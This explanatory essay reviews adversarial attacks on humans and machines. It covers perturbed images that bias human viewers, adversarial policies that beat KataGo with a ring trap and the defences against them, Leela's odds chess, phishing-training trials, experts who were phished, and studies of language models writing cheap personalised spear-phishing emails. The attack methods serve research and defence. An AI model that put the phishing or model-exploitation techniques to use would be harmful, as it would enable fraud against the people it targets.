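### A bias is not yet a mistake

People can pick the more cat-like of two omelette pictures without mistaking either for a cat. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. Even with perturbations of 16 steps, people made relatively few errors when classifying a single altered picture. The unhurried viewers who confused cats with dogs in the earlier test saw perturbations of up to 32 steps.

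A rough calculation shows how little a bias of this size would affect classification. Suppose that a viewer's impression of how cat-like a picture is varies from one look to the next along a bell curve. The difference between two such impressions then has a standard deviation √2 times as large. If the viewer picks the predicted version 52% of the time, the average impressions differ by

√2 × Φ⁻¹(0.52) ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

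where Φ⁻¹ again gives a point on the standard bell curve. If the viewer would mistake the picture for a cat on 1% of looks anyway, a shift of 0.07 raises that to about 1.2%. Even a bias of 6 points, typical of experiment 4 as a whole, would raise it only to about 1.7%.

The experiment does not refute Wichmann and Geirhos's crocodile conjecture, which concerns changes of at most 1% of the brightness range. Changes of up to 2 steps (0.8%) are within that limit, but the experiment recorded which of two pictures people chose, not how they classified a picture.

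A slight preference could still matter when people are almost indifferent and an attacker can reach millions of them. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, raised concerns about targeted manipulation in a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He asked the audience which of two pictures looked more like a cat, and estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the one altered towards "cat" by at most 2 steps, a split of about 60 to 40. That effect is far stronger than the experiments found, but he showed only one pair and the audience could see each other's hands. Veerabadran and colleagues note that they tested only categories of object, so it is unknown whether an attack could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy.

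### Which network designs the attack

Experiment 5 compared two kinds of network as sources of perturbations. Convolutional networks, which are loosely modelled on the visual cortex, apply the same small filters across the whole image. Self-attention networks can relate distant parts of an image directly, and they rely somewhat more on shape. Each kind of network now altered one version of a photograph towards the same class, within a limit of 16 steps. The 396 participants chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 points more often than chance.

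Perturbations from self-attention networks fell more along edges, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that these networks represent images more like people do. But this experiment did not vary the question as experiment 4 did, so people may partly have been choosing the version with more visible structure, regardless of the class. When the researchers varied the question and tested each kind of network separately, the biases were 2.5 and 1.5 points, and the difference was not statistically clear.

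### Steering people from one animal to another

Gaziv and colleagues showed 119 people, recruited online, one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds. Participants then had unlimited time to choose what they saw from nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. In the main comparisons, the perturbations had an ℓ2 length of at most 30. Untargeted perturbations were designed to stop a network from classifying the picture as its original category, while targeted ones were designed to make the network classify it as a specific one of the other eight.

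Some wrong answers come from people who weren't looking. To estimate each person's share γ of random answers, the researchers mixed in pictures of a plain blue circle or triangle. If a person gave some answer at a rate p′, they corrected it to

p = (p′ − γ/9)/(1 − γ).

The average γ was 4.9%, so a corrected rate of 60% corresponds to about 58% of actual answers.

The most effective perturbations came from a network that had undergone adversarial training with a budget of 3. When they were untargeted, about 90% of viewers' reports differed from the original category. The supplement to the published version of the study, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports an error rate of 11.6% for unaltered photographs and only 13.4% for photographs with random noise of length 30, so the size of the perturbations alone cannot explain the effect.

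The 90% figure shows that the perturbations removed or outweighed the evidence for the original animal, but not that people saw a different one, because someone guessing among the nine options would miss the original 89% of the time. The targeted version does show this, since people named the prescribed animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing.

The targeted attack did not depend much on the choice of photograph. It succeeded 51% of the time with pictures of the same animals from another source, and 55% with arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. With random static instead of a photograph, it succeeded 70% of the time, although the results often looked unconvincing for some animals. The attack also worked, less strongly, for new targets such as koalas and lobsters. Some images had as few as two viewers, so the averages are more reliable than the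 result for any single picture.

Longer viewing made little difference in a test described in the supplement, which used untargeted perturbations with a length of 20. People reported a category other than the original about equally often at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. In 800 milliseconds a person can move their eyes two or three times, and feedback within the visual cortex has plenty of time to act. Elsayed and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that people with time to look might also be vulnerable, but to different images from the ones that fool ordinary networks. The result supports that suggestion, though nobody in the test had more than a second to look.

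### Why ordinary networks make poor guides

In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, targeted perturbations guided by an ordinary network had no effect on people, and untargeted ones had very little. Veerabadran and colleagues' results fit this. People still classified their pictures correctly most of the time, although the perturbations could be almost as long as those Gaziv and colleagues used (16 steps on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels allows a length of up to 28).

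An attack takes whatever path changes the network's answer fastest. For an ordinary network, that path consists mostly of faint patterns that people don't use. Suppose that a picture can change in two perpendicular directions. One alters features that both people and the network use, and the network's response to it has a slope of 1. The other alters patterns that only this network uses, with a slope of 20. The steepest path then puts only

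1/√(1² + 20²) ≈ 5%

of its length into the shared direction, so a perturbation of length 30 moves the picture by 1.5 in a way that matters to people. If adversarial training reduced the second slope from 20 to 1, the share would be 1/√2, or 71%, and the same perturbation would move the picture by 21.

Real networks have far more than two directions, but the results fit this account. Perturbations built on an adversarially trained network also transferred better to a second network with the same design and training but a different random start. McNeal and Ratan Murty found a similar pattern in networks fitted to brain scans. A network trained with a budget of 1 was a worse guide than the one trained with a budget of 3, and increasing the budget to 10 made the untargeted attack on people less effective.

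The small effects of 2018 were therefore partly due to weak attacks and did not measure how robust people are. When perturbations were built on a sibling of an adversarially trained network, they had to be about twice as large for people as for that network to cause the same share of errors. People were still more robust, but by much less than researchers had assumed, and a better guide model could narrow the gap further. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that people acquire their robustness through anything like adversarial training.

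### Whether a length of 30 is small

A change of length 30, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, shifts each colour value by about 20 steps, or 8% of the range. That is ten times the length used to train the guide network, and two and a half times the maximum length possible under the usual benchmark limit of 8 steps per colour value. People can easily see such a change if they compare the original and altered pictures.

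Gaziv and colleagues call the budget small partly because random noise of this length hardly affects people's answers. But random changes mostly cancel out, as they did for the classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, so people's tolerance for noise is weak evidence of how much a well-chosen change can alter a picture. Changing all three colour values of a pixel by a quarter of the range uses 0.1875 (3 × 0.25²) of the available squared length of 900 (30²). An attacker could therefore change 4,800 pixels by that much, an area of about 69 by 69 pixels, which is large enough for a faint but recognisable frog.

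The other reason is that two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart, so 30 is less than a quarter of the way from one to the other. Much of that distance comes from background, lighting and other features that have little to do with the animal shown. A fairer comparison is with a different kind of change of the same size. The researchers also blended each photograph with one of the target animal, limiting the change to a length of 30, and people named the target no more often than they did for unaltered photographs. The guided perturbations were therefore far more efficient than blending. Nobody tested what a skilled illustrator could do within the same limit, which would show whether the attack found a special weakness or just an efficient way to draw.

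### Fooled viewers or changed pictures

If an altered picture of a dog now contains a frog, a person who answers "frog" may be right. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* examined this problem on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. An attack limited to 8 steps had fooled the best network in the study on 2,629 of 10,000 images. Three members of the research team classified those images and rated their own confidence, as did OpenAI's GPT-4.

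The three people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and the rest didn't clearly show anything. If people had correctly classified every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole set would have been about 90%.

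The paper concludes that the attack is flawed and proposes removing invalid images from the benchmark. Removing them is reasonable for measuring how far networks are from human performance, since no network should have to beat people at recognising a picture that no longer shows its subject. But the filtered benchmark doesn't work as a test of people, because it brings back the definition under which they are always right. Three raters who helped design the study are also too few to settle which images are invalid.

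Whether "frog" is a mistake depends partly on what the viewer is supposed to judge. It may be the right description of the altered picture, but it is wrong about which animal was photographed, which is what matters to someone relying on the photograph as evidence. Ordinary photo editing causes the same error, though, and people don't usually regard being deceived by a good forgery as a peculiar defect of human vision. Gaziv and colleagues' targeted pictures seem closer to efficient forgeries than to the altered panda of 2014, which still looked like a panda to people. Veerabadran and colleagues' pictures are much more like the panda, and had a correspondingly slight effect on people.

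### Images that divide people

If people differ in where they draw the border between two categories, an attacker could target one person. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, tested this with handwritten digits. They had a program generate new images, rather than alter existing ones within a set limit on the changes. The program adjusted each image until two classifiers labelled it differently, for example as a 3 and a 7, or until a single classifier rated both digits about equally likely. Another network, trained on people's judgements, kept the images looking like digits.

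Wei and colleagues recruited 400 people online, excluded 154 who failed attention checks, and kept 116,715 answers to 19,943 images. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits. The researchers counted an image as successfully dividing people if each digit also received at least 10% of the answers. That threshold is low because each image had only about six viewers, so a single careless answer could meet it.

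The second stage is more relevant to adversaries. Eighteen people came to the laboratory in groups of three, and each classified about 500 images. Wei and colleagues adjusted a separate copy of a network to predict each person's answers. For every pair within a group, they generated about 180 images meant to make one person see one digit and the other see another. Compared with the first set of images, the pair split between the two intended digits about 3 percentage points more often. When they split, the share of cases in which each person saw the digit intended for them was also higher, by about 12 points.

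These gains are small, and they don't show people making errors, because ambiguous digits have no correct answer. But the method needed only a few hundred answers from each person, and it revealed differences between people that an attack designed for the average viewer would miss.

### Whether robust networks see as people do

Adversarially trained networks are good guides to human perception, but resistance to attack and resemblance to people are only loosely related. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 networks on 106 tests, many of which measure similarity to primate brains or human behaviour. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7%, and only at the smallest of three limits on how much an image could be changed. The largest limit was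 just 1 step out of 255, so the study provides little evidence about stronger attacks.

In 2026, Reznik and colleagues asked instead whether robust networks resemble people. They took four strong adversarially trained classifiers and searched for images to which two of them confidently gave different labels. One might label an image a golden retriever and the other a garbage truck. An image generator produced the candidates, so most contained something like an object, even if a strange one. The search needed only the classifiers' outputs, not their gradients.

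The final set had 1,008 images. Sixty people each judged 168 of them with no time limit, choosing between the two categories that the classifiers had reported and rating their confidence. Each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same image matched an individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

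The scores near 50% are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. The two classifiers always disagree on these images, so every human choice agrees with exactly one of them, and the four scores must average 50%. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others did. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier with the same category boundaries as people would have scored about 86%. None of the four came near that, even on images that all ten viewers classified the same way.

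Images that the search had not aimed at a given classifier are a better measure of how closely it resembles people. On those images, the same four classifiers matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 adversarially trained classifiers, not used to make the images, averaged 67.3%, while one person matched another 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that resisted attacks better did not clearly match people more often. The images were chosen to make robust networks disagree, so the gap between classifiers and people is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

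These findings are compatible with Gaziv and colleagues' success, because a network can share enough features with people to guide an attack on them and still have many of its category boundaries in different places. Adversarial training requires a network to keep its answer when a photograph changes slightly, but it doesn't determine where the boundary between dog and truck falls among images unlike any photograph.

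The comparison was also easier for the people than for the four classifiers, because nobody had optimised the images against any of the participants. The classifiers scored about 50% when targeted and 65% to 72% when not. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2015 suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that biological visual systems may have individual weaknesses of the same kind, hidden because it is so hard to target one observer. Of these experiments, only Wei and colleagues' laboratory test, with 18 people and handwritten digits, tried to target individual observers.

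## From 2023: human and machine champions beaten by targeted play

In a board game, a player who loses from a winning position must have made at least one error, whereas people can disagree about whether a viewer who sees a frog in an altered photograph of a dog has made a mistake. The attacker also has to obey the rules of the game, so there is no need to argue, as there is with altered images, about how large a change is fair.

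Games also measure skill well. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points below an opponent should on average score

1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

of the available points, which is 9% for a gap of 400 and 0.3% for a gap of 1,000. The formula treats skill as a single quantity, so a player who beats a champion should also beat everyone the champion beats. An attacker who beats the champion but loses to beginners has found a particular weakness in the champion.

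### A program trained only to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. With 128 visits, KataGo already plays better than any human.

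Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights and could not compute gradients. It trained only on its own moves, not KataGo's, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. The attacker started with random moves against an early, weak version of KataGo, and the researchers gave it a stronger opponent each time it won often enough.

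The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and repeated the training.

The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. Even with 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one graphics processor, about 14% of the computing Wang and colleagues estimated for training KataGo. A later estimate of KataGo's training computing lowers this share to 10%.

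The attacker places a small group of stones that looks certain to be captured, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo could save the ring with simple moves, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. The researchers tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost, each taken at the last point where it could still have won. It chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion search visits. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs evaluate rings poorly because rings are rare in normal games.

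Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the team's Go expert, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone.

### Why beginners beat the attacker

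The attacking program plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It then played more than 2,300 games in a month on the public server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It gives up most of the board to build its trap, so it loses heavily if the opponent saves the ring.

This is good evidence that people do not share KataGo's weakness, but not that they have no weaknesses of their own. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, and when it played people it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo's. Experiments that show people images optimised against ordinary networks have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the attacker would not have done much better with an accurate model of its human opponents, because its tricks worked poorly even on some other versions of KataGo. They are probably right about this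 attacker, but one trained against people from the start might find different tricks.

Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before. Years of ordinary use did not rule out a hidden weakness in KataGo, so centuries of ordinary play between people are weak evidence that strong human players have none.

Greater skill sometimes made a program easier to trap. One early version of KataGo became harder to beat as the attacker's training went on, apparently because this version made many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, and some of them happened to save its stones. Human beginners also make such moves. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this protection disappears once a player learns that the moves are usually wasted.

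### Three defences and what it cost to beat them

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developers had been using the first since December 2022. They started well under 1% of KataGo's training games from positions that contained the ring pattern. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they trained a new Go program built on a transformer, a self-attention network. At the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, whose small filters might fail to track a long ring.

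They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table gives their results.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate (defender's visits) | Attacker's computing cost, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Unneeded gift of two stones | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
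| Nine rounds of training | Ring around a very small group | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Long ring, by a separately trained attacker | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The last compute figure is misleading, because the transformer took little compute to train and the attacker's total includes training the original attacker. Adapting that attacker to the transformer took 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

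In the gift attack, KataGo let the attacker capture two stones in a sequence that relied on taking one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves that rule forbids.

The defences did help. After the nine rounds of training, the program lost few games to attackers it had trained against, and it rarely lost to the separately trained attacker when it searched more deeply. But it lost 66% of its games against the original, undefended KataGo, so the extra robustness came with weaker ordinary play. Finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks the program could train against.

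Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could defend against all of these attacks virtually every time, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring. They did not test this experimentally, and their standard assumes that an all-knowing observer chooses when the amateur takes over, which already hints to the amateur that something is wrong. The attacker's low rank on the public server is stronger evidence, because nobody told its human opponents when to be careful.

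The transformer also lost more often to the original attacker as its ordinary play improved during training, as did a convolutional network trained for comparison. Better ordinary play did not remove the weakness, but this result involves only one attack, designed for KataGo, and the two programs may have become more vulnerable because they came to play more like KataGo.

### Go in 2026

KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. According to its training site, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, the main training run began switching to them in late August, and the strongest KataGo network is now a transformer. No published test seems to show whether the new networks resist the ring attack. The earlier transformer's failure suggests that changing the type of network is not enough, but Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would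 resist the attack. They also list five other strong Go programs that lost to the ring attack, including Tencent's FineArt.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo by two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported this as a first for a human. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. He had five hours plus 30 seconds per move, according to a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin chose an opening that filled much of the board early, then tried to protect the lead and avoid fights.

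Shin, the world's best player, needed a two-stone advantage and won by playing well, not by trapping the program. Pelrine, an amateur who knew the trick, could give KataGo nine stones and still win. The versions and settings differed, so the 11-stone gap gives only a rough idea of how much a player can gain by exploiting a specific weakness.

### Chess against an opponent without a queen

Chess provides a test in which people are the targets. Leela Chess Zero, a program that also learned from self-play, offers online games that it starts without some of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) values the queen, the most valuable piece, at about eight pawns at the start of a game, and a knight at about three. A competent player with an extra queen should win, so a loss means the player made serious mistakes.

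The table shows roughly how highly rated a person must be to score half the points. For comparison, the grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500 from the International Chess Federation (FIDE).

| Leela's handicap | Time for each player | Break-even FIDE rating |
|---|---|---|
| No queen | 1 minute, plus 1 second per move | 2550 |
| No queen | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds per move | 2350 |
| No queen, but the person has one knight fewer | 3 minutes, plus 1 second per move | 2600 |
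| One knight fewer | Long tournament games | 2600 |
| Two knights fewer | Long tournament games | 2000 |

The first two rows are informal estimates by people who follow the bot, and its strength changes with each upgrade. The third row comes from Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026), an account of a contest for titled players. At that time limit, only the winner, Xiong, broke even. Leela performed more than 100 points higher in the faster games. Jaan Ehlvest, once among the world's top five, also lost a three-minute match despite having an extra queen, winning one game and losing three.

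More time helps people considerably, as it did with the altered photographs of 2018. The improvement seems to come mainly from the people, because Leela reportedly does not adapt to the clock or to the individual. According to a comment quoted in the forum discussion *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way*, it assumes a fixed opponent level for each handicap.

Olli Järviniemi described the experience in a short account, *The Addictiveness & Adversarialness of Playing against LeelaQueenOdds*, which the *'AI chess' directory* dates to 2025. Järviniemi needed more than 50 games to win one at one minute plus one second per move, but could compete at three minutes plus two seconds. Järviniemi felt that Leela was attacking weak spots and exploiting human blind spots. This is one player's impression, and losing to any much stronger opponent might feel similar.

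### Exploiting people or just playing better

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between safe play and exploitation. Choosing each option at random a third of the time guarantees an even result on average, whatever the opponent does. If an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%. That is better than playing at random, but anyone who notices the habit can win every round with scissors.

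Leela's handicap play is exploitative in this sense. If it assumed perfect replies when starting without a queen, every move would look equally hopeless. Its developers first set it to treat opponents as weaker than itself. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, networks later trained for particular handicaps were much stronger. According to a comment on Gillen's *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (2025), one version used to play worse when it searched more than about 1,000 positions, because it found the refutations of its best ideas. It won more often with moves that a careful opponent could have refuted.

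That does not show that Leela exploits specifically human habits, because accounts of its training differ. The comment on Gillen's article mentions Maia, a network that imitates human players, while other accounts describe an opponent that searches only about 40 positions per move. If the second account is right, Leela may have learned to beat any opponent with limited foresight.

One way to find out would be to have the handicap network and an ordinary strong program each start without a queen and play against people and against weak programs that normally perform as well as those people. If the handicap network outscored the ordinary program by the same margin against both groups, it would simply be better at beating fallible opponents, whereas a much larger margin against people would mean it was exploiting errors typical of people. A player in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, another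 forum discussion, expects the network's tricks to work less well against programs, but no published comparison seems to exist.

Even a positive result would be weaker than the one in Go, because Leela is a far better chess player than any human. The human equivalent of KataGo's failure would be a program that reliably beats grandmasters in even games but loses to novices. Nobody has reported such a program, but nobody seems to have searched for one as Wang and colleagues searched for KataGo's weakness. Their attacker needed about a million practice games against opponents that never learned from their losses. A network that imitates grandmasters could replace them during training, as Dezfouli's simulated players replaced volunteers. Real grandmasters would still have the advantage of learning as they played. Xiong found that many earlier one-minute games against Leela without its queen had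 been good preparation for the 2026 contest.

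## To 2026: social engineering of trained staff and security experts

Criminals can practise on millions of ordinary people by sending fraudulent emails and keeping the wording that works, whereas no grandmaster would play a million practice games against an attacker. Phishing uses such messages to get people to reveal a password or open a harmful file. It is a form of social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving access, money or information. Many employers train their staff to resist phishing, and some have let researchers measure the results.

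### What training achieves

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails at random times. Employees knew that such exercises took place but didn't know about the study. They clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and for 4.14% of all the emails they went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password.

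Over the whole period, 32.1% of employees clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to click on every email, the figure would have been 1 − (1 − 0.0567)⁸, or about 37%. The two figures are close, so a small group of gullible people can't account for most of the clicks. Experience with computers protected employees less than one might expect. Those who spent the day using one specialised program clicked most often, but office workers who used computers for everything did not differ clearly from field staff who rarely used them.

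Half of the employees saw a training page whenever they fell for an email. They clicked 3,593 times, while the other half clicked 3,087 times. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given people a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. An automatic banner warning that an email looked suspicious worked much better. Employees clicked on about 10% of emails without a banner and 3.6% of those with one. A more detailed banner that listed the reasons for suspicion was not clearly better than the short one.

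A trial at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, was slightly more favourable to training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analysed results from 19,789 full-time employees, who received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. The hospital assigned them at random to five groups. People in the control group who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and each of these was either general or about the email that had just fooled them.

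On average, employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. People who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than people who had taken it long before. The training had little effect partly because few employees read the material. Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later. More careful people may be more likely to finish an exercise, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished a page of advice were no less likely to click later.

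The choice of email affected clicks far more than training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. Training cut clicks on a fake login warning from 3.4% to about 1.1%, but it made almost no difference on the holiday email (31.0% in the control group and an average of 30.8% in the training groups). On the next most effective email, about the dress code, training cut clicks from 30.0% to about 27.1%. An attacker who can try several emails will use the most effective one, so the average improvement overstates the protection.

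### Why a low click rate is not enough

A company whose employees are right 94% of the time can still be almost certain to let an attacker in. Suppose that a criminal emails 1,000 employees, that each clicks with probability p, and that they decide independently. The chance of at least one click is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰.

At the 5.67% rate that Lain and colleagues measured, the chance that nobody clicks is about 1 in 2 × 10²⁵.

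| Chance that each person clicks | Expected clicks among 1,000 people | Chance of at least one click |
|---|---|---|
| 5.67% (average in the company trial) | 57 | Almost 100% |
| 1.82% (least effective hospital email) | 18 | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1.0% |

To keep the risk of even one click at 1%, each employee would have to make the right choice about 99,999 times in 100,000. Employees may warn one another, so their decisions are not independent, and not every click leads to a break-in. But 73% of the clicks in the company trial led to a dangerous action, so the margin is too wide for these corrections to matter much.

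An organisation therefore faces a worst-case problem even if each employee performs well on average. The attacker can choose the person, the email and the day, and needs only one combination that works. The volume of email makes this harder to defend against. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them automatically. If its defences handled 99.9% of the rest correctly, about 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still get through.

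The same arithmetic helps defenders when one report is enough to expose an attack. In the company trial, employees reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated emails, or 9.4%. If 50 people receive the same email and each has a 9.4% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is above 99%. Lain and colleagues found that a company could use these reports to detect a new campaign within minutes. But this works only if many people receive the same message, so it offers little protection against an email written for one person.

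### Experts deceived in their own field

Troy Hunt, an Australian security researcher, runs a service that tells people when their personal data has leaked, and regularly discusses scams on the radio. In 2025 he gave his password and a one-time login code to a fake copy of Mailchimp, the service that sends his newsletter. An automated attack then copied about 16,000 subscriber records. Hunt writes in *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List* that he had spent part of the day before the attack discussing phishing-resistant logins with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

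Hunt largely blames tiredness from bad jet lag, and says the email was just urgent enough to worry him without seeming alarmist. His password manager normally fills in his password on sites it recognises. It did not do so this time, which was a warning sign, but he was used to this because many genuine companies use more than one web address. The sender's full address was another warning sign, but his phone did not show it, and by the time his computer did, he had already decided to log in. He had recognised many similar emails before, and doubts that the attacker singled him out.

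Software developers have been valuable targets too. Many programs reuse packages of free code from npm, a public registry, so anyone who takes over a package maintainer's account can send harmful code to many computers. In September 2025 a fake security email deceived Josh Junon, who helped maintain packages with 2.6 billion weekly downloads. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Community Thwarts Massive npm Supply Chain Attack*, Junon said the email looked "very legitimate" and blamed a stressful week. In another public comment he described a panicky morning trying to clear his task list. He had followed the link on his phone instead of going directly to the site as he normally would. The Stack reports that the attack was discovered within two hours and that the thieves took less than $1,000 in cryptocurrency.

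In March 2026, attackers approached Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios, a software package with more than 300 million weekly downloads, according to Techzine. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the attackers as a North Korean group. Posing as the founder of a real company, they spent about two weeks deceiving him, using a convincing online workspace and a video meeting with several apparent colleagues. During the meeting, he installed what he took to be a missing update, which gave the attackers control of his computer. Saayman blamed the plausible context rather than fatigue or haste.

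*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces Saayman's description, in which everything "looked legit and was done in a professional manner". Like the fake betting shop in the wire con, the setting supplied the evidence a cautious person would look for. The harmful versions of axios stayed online for almost three hours. Outsiders detected them within about 40 minutes, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete the first warnings.

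These cases became known because the victims were prominent and unusually open, so they do not show how often experts fall for such tricks. Hunt's earlier successes suggest that expertise lowers the rate. But an attacker can keep trying, and Hunt's knowledge of phishing did not help him the morning he was too tired to use it.

### AI-written phishing

Spear phishing, or tailoring a fraudulent message to one person, used to take skilled work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could do that work. The study recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An AI system searched for public information about some of them and wrote each a separate message.

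The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing, 54% for emails by either human experts or AI alone, and 56% for emails by AI with human help. Each group had only about 25 people, so the 54% rates have a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The human experts also wrote a single email for their whole group. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that AI makes tailored phishing cheap than that AI matches an expert who studies each target. Participants were also expecting emails based on their interests, which probably made them less suspicious than usual.

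*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested personalised phishing on 7,700 people, using their email addresses to look up information about them. According to Phishing Tackle, a security company, personalised emails nearly tripled the click rate of generic ones and cost about three US cents each. At that price, an attacker could write a different message to each of 1,000 employees for about $30, and a report from one employee would be less likely to help the others recognise the attack.

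Personal details may also make people less likely to report an email. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written emails based on facts the workers had supplied about their jobs. The emails had four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace to a colleague and a shared project. With each additional level, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. As the detail increased, participants who would not open the link became less likely to report the email and more likely to delete it, which protects them but doesn't warn other employees.

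Some details made participants suspicious because they were wrong or did not suit the way their workplace communicated. The participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, so Francia and colleagues did not measure how many of them the emails would have fooled. Before the test, 93% said they were very or somewhat confident they could detect phishing. In another experiment, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that AI-written emails seemed realistic even to people with moderate knowledge of the subject. None of these results shows how security experts would compare with other people who received the same AI-written messages.

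Official figures show that phishing is common, but not how much of it is due to AI. Heiding and colleagues report that phishing complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. Francia and colleagues note that phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) still make up a large share of complaints. Business email compromise, in which criminals often pose as a company's executives or suppliers, has the highest median losses. These figures are incomplete because people who never notice a deception do not report it.

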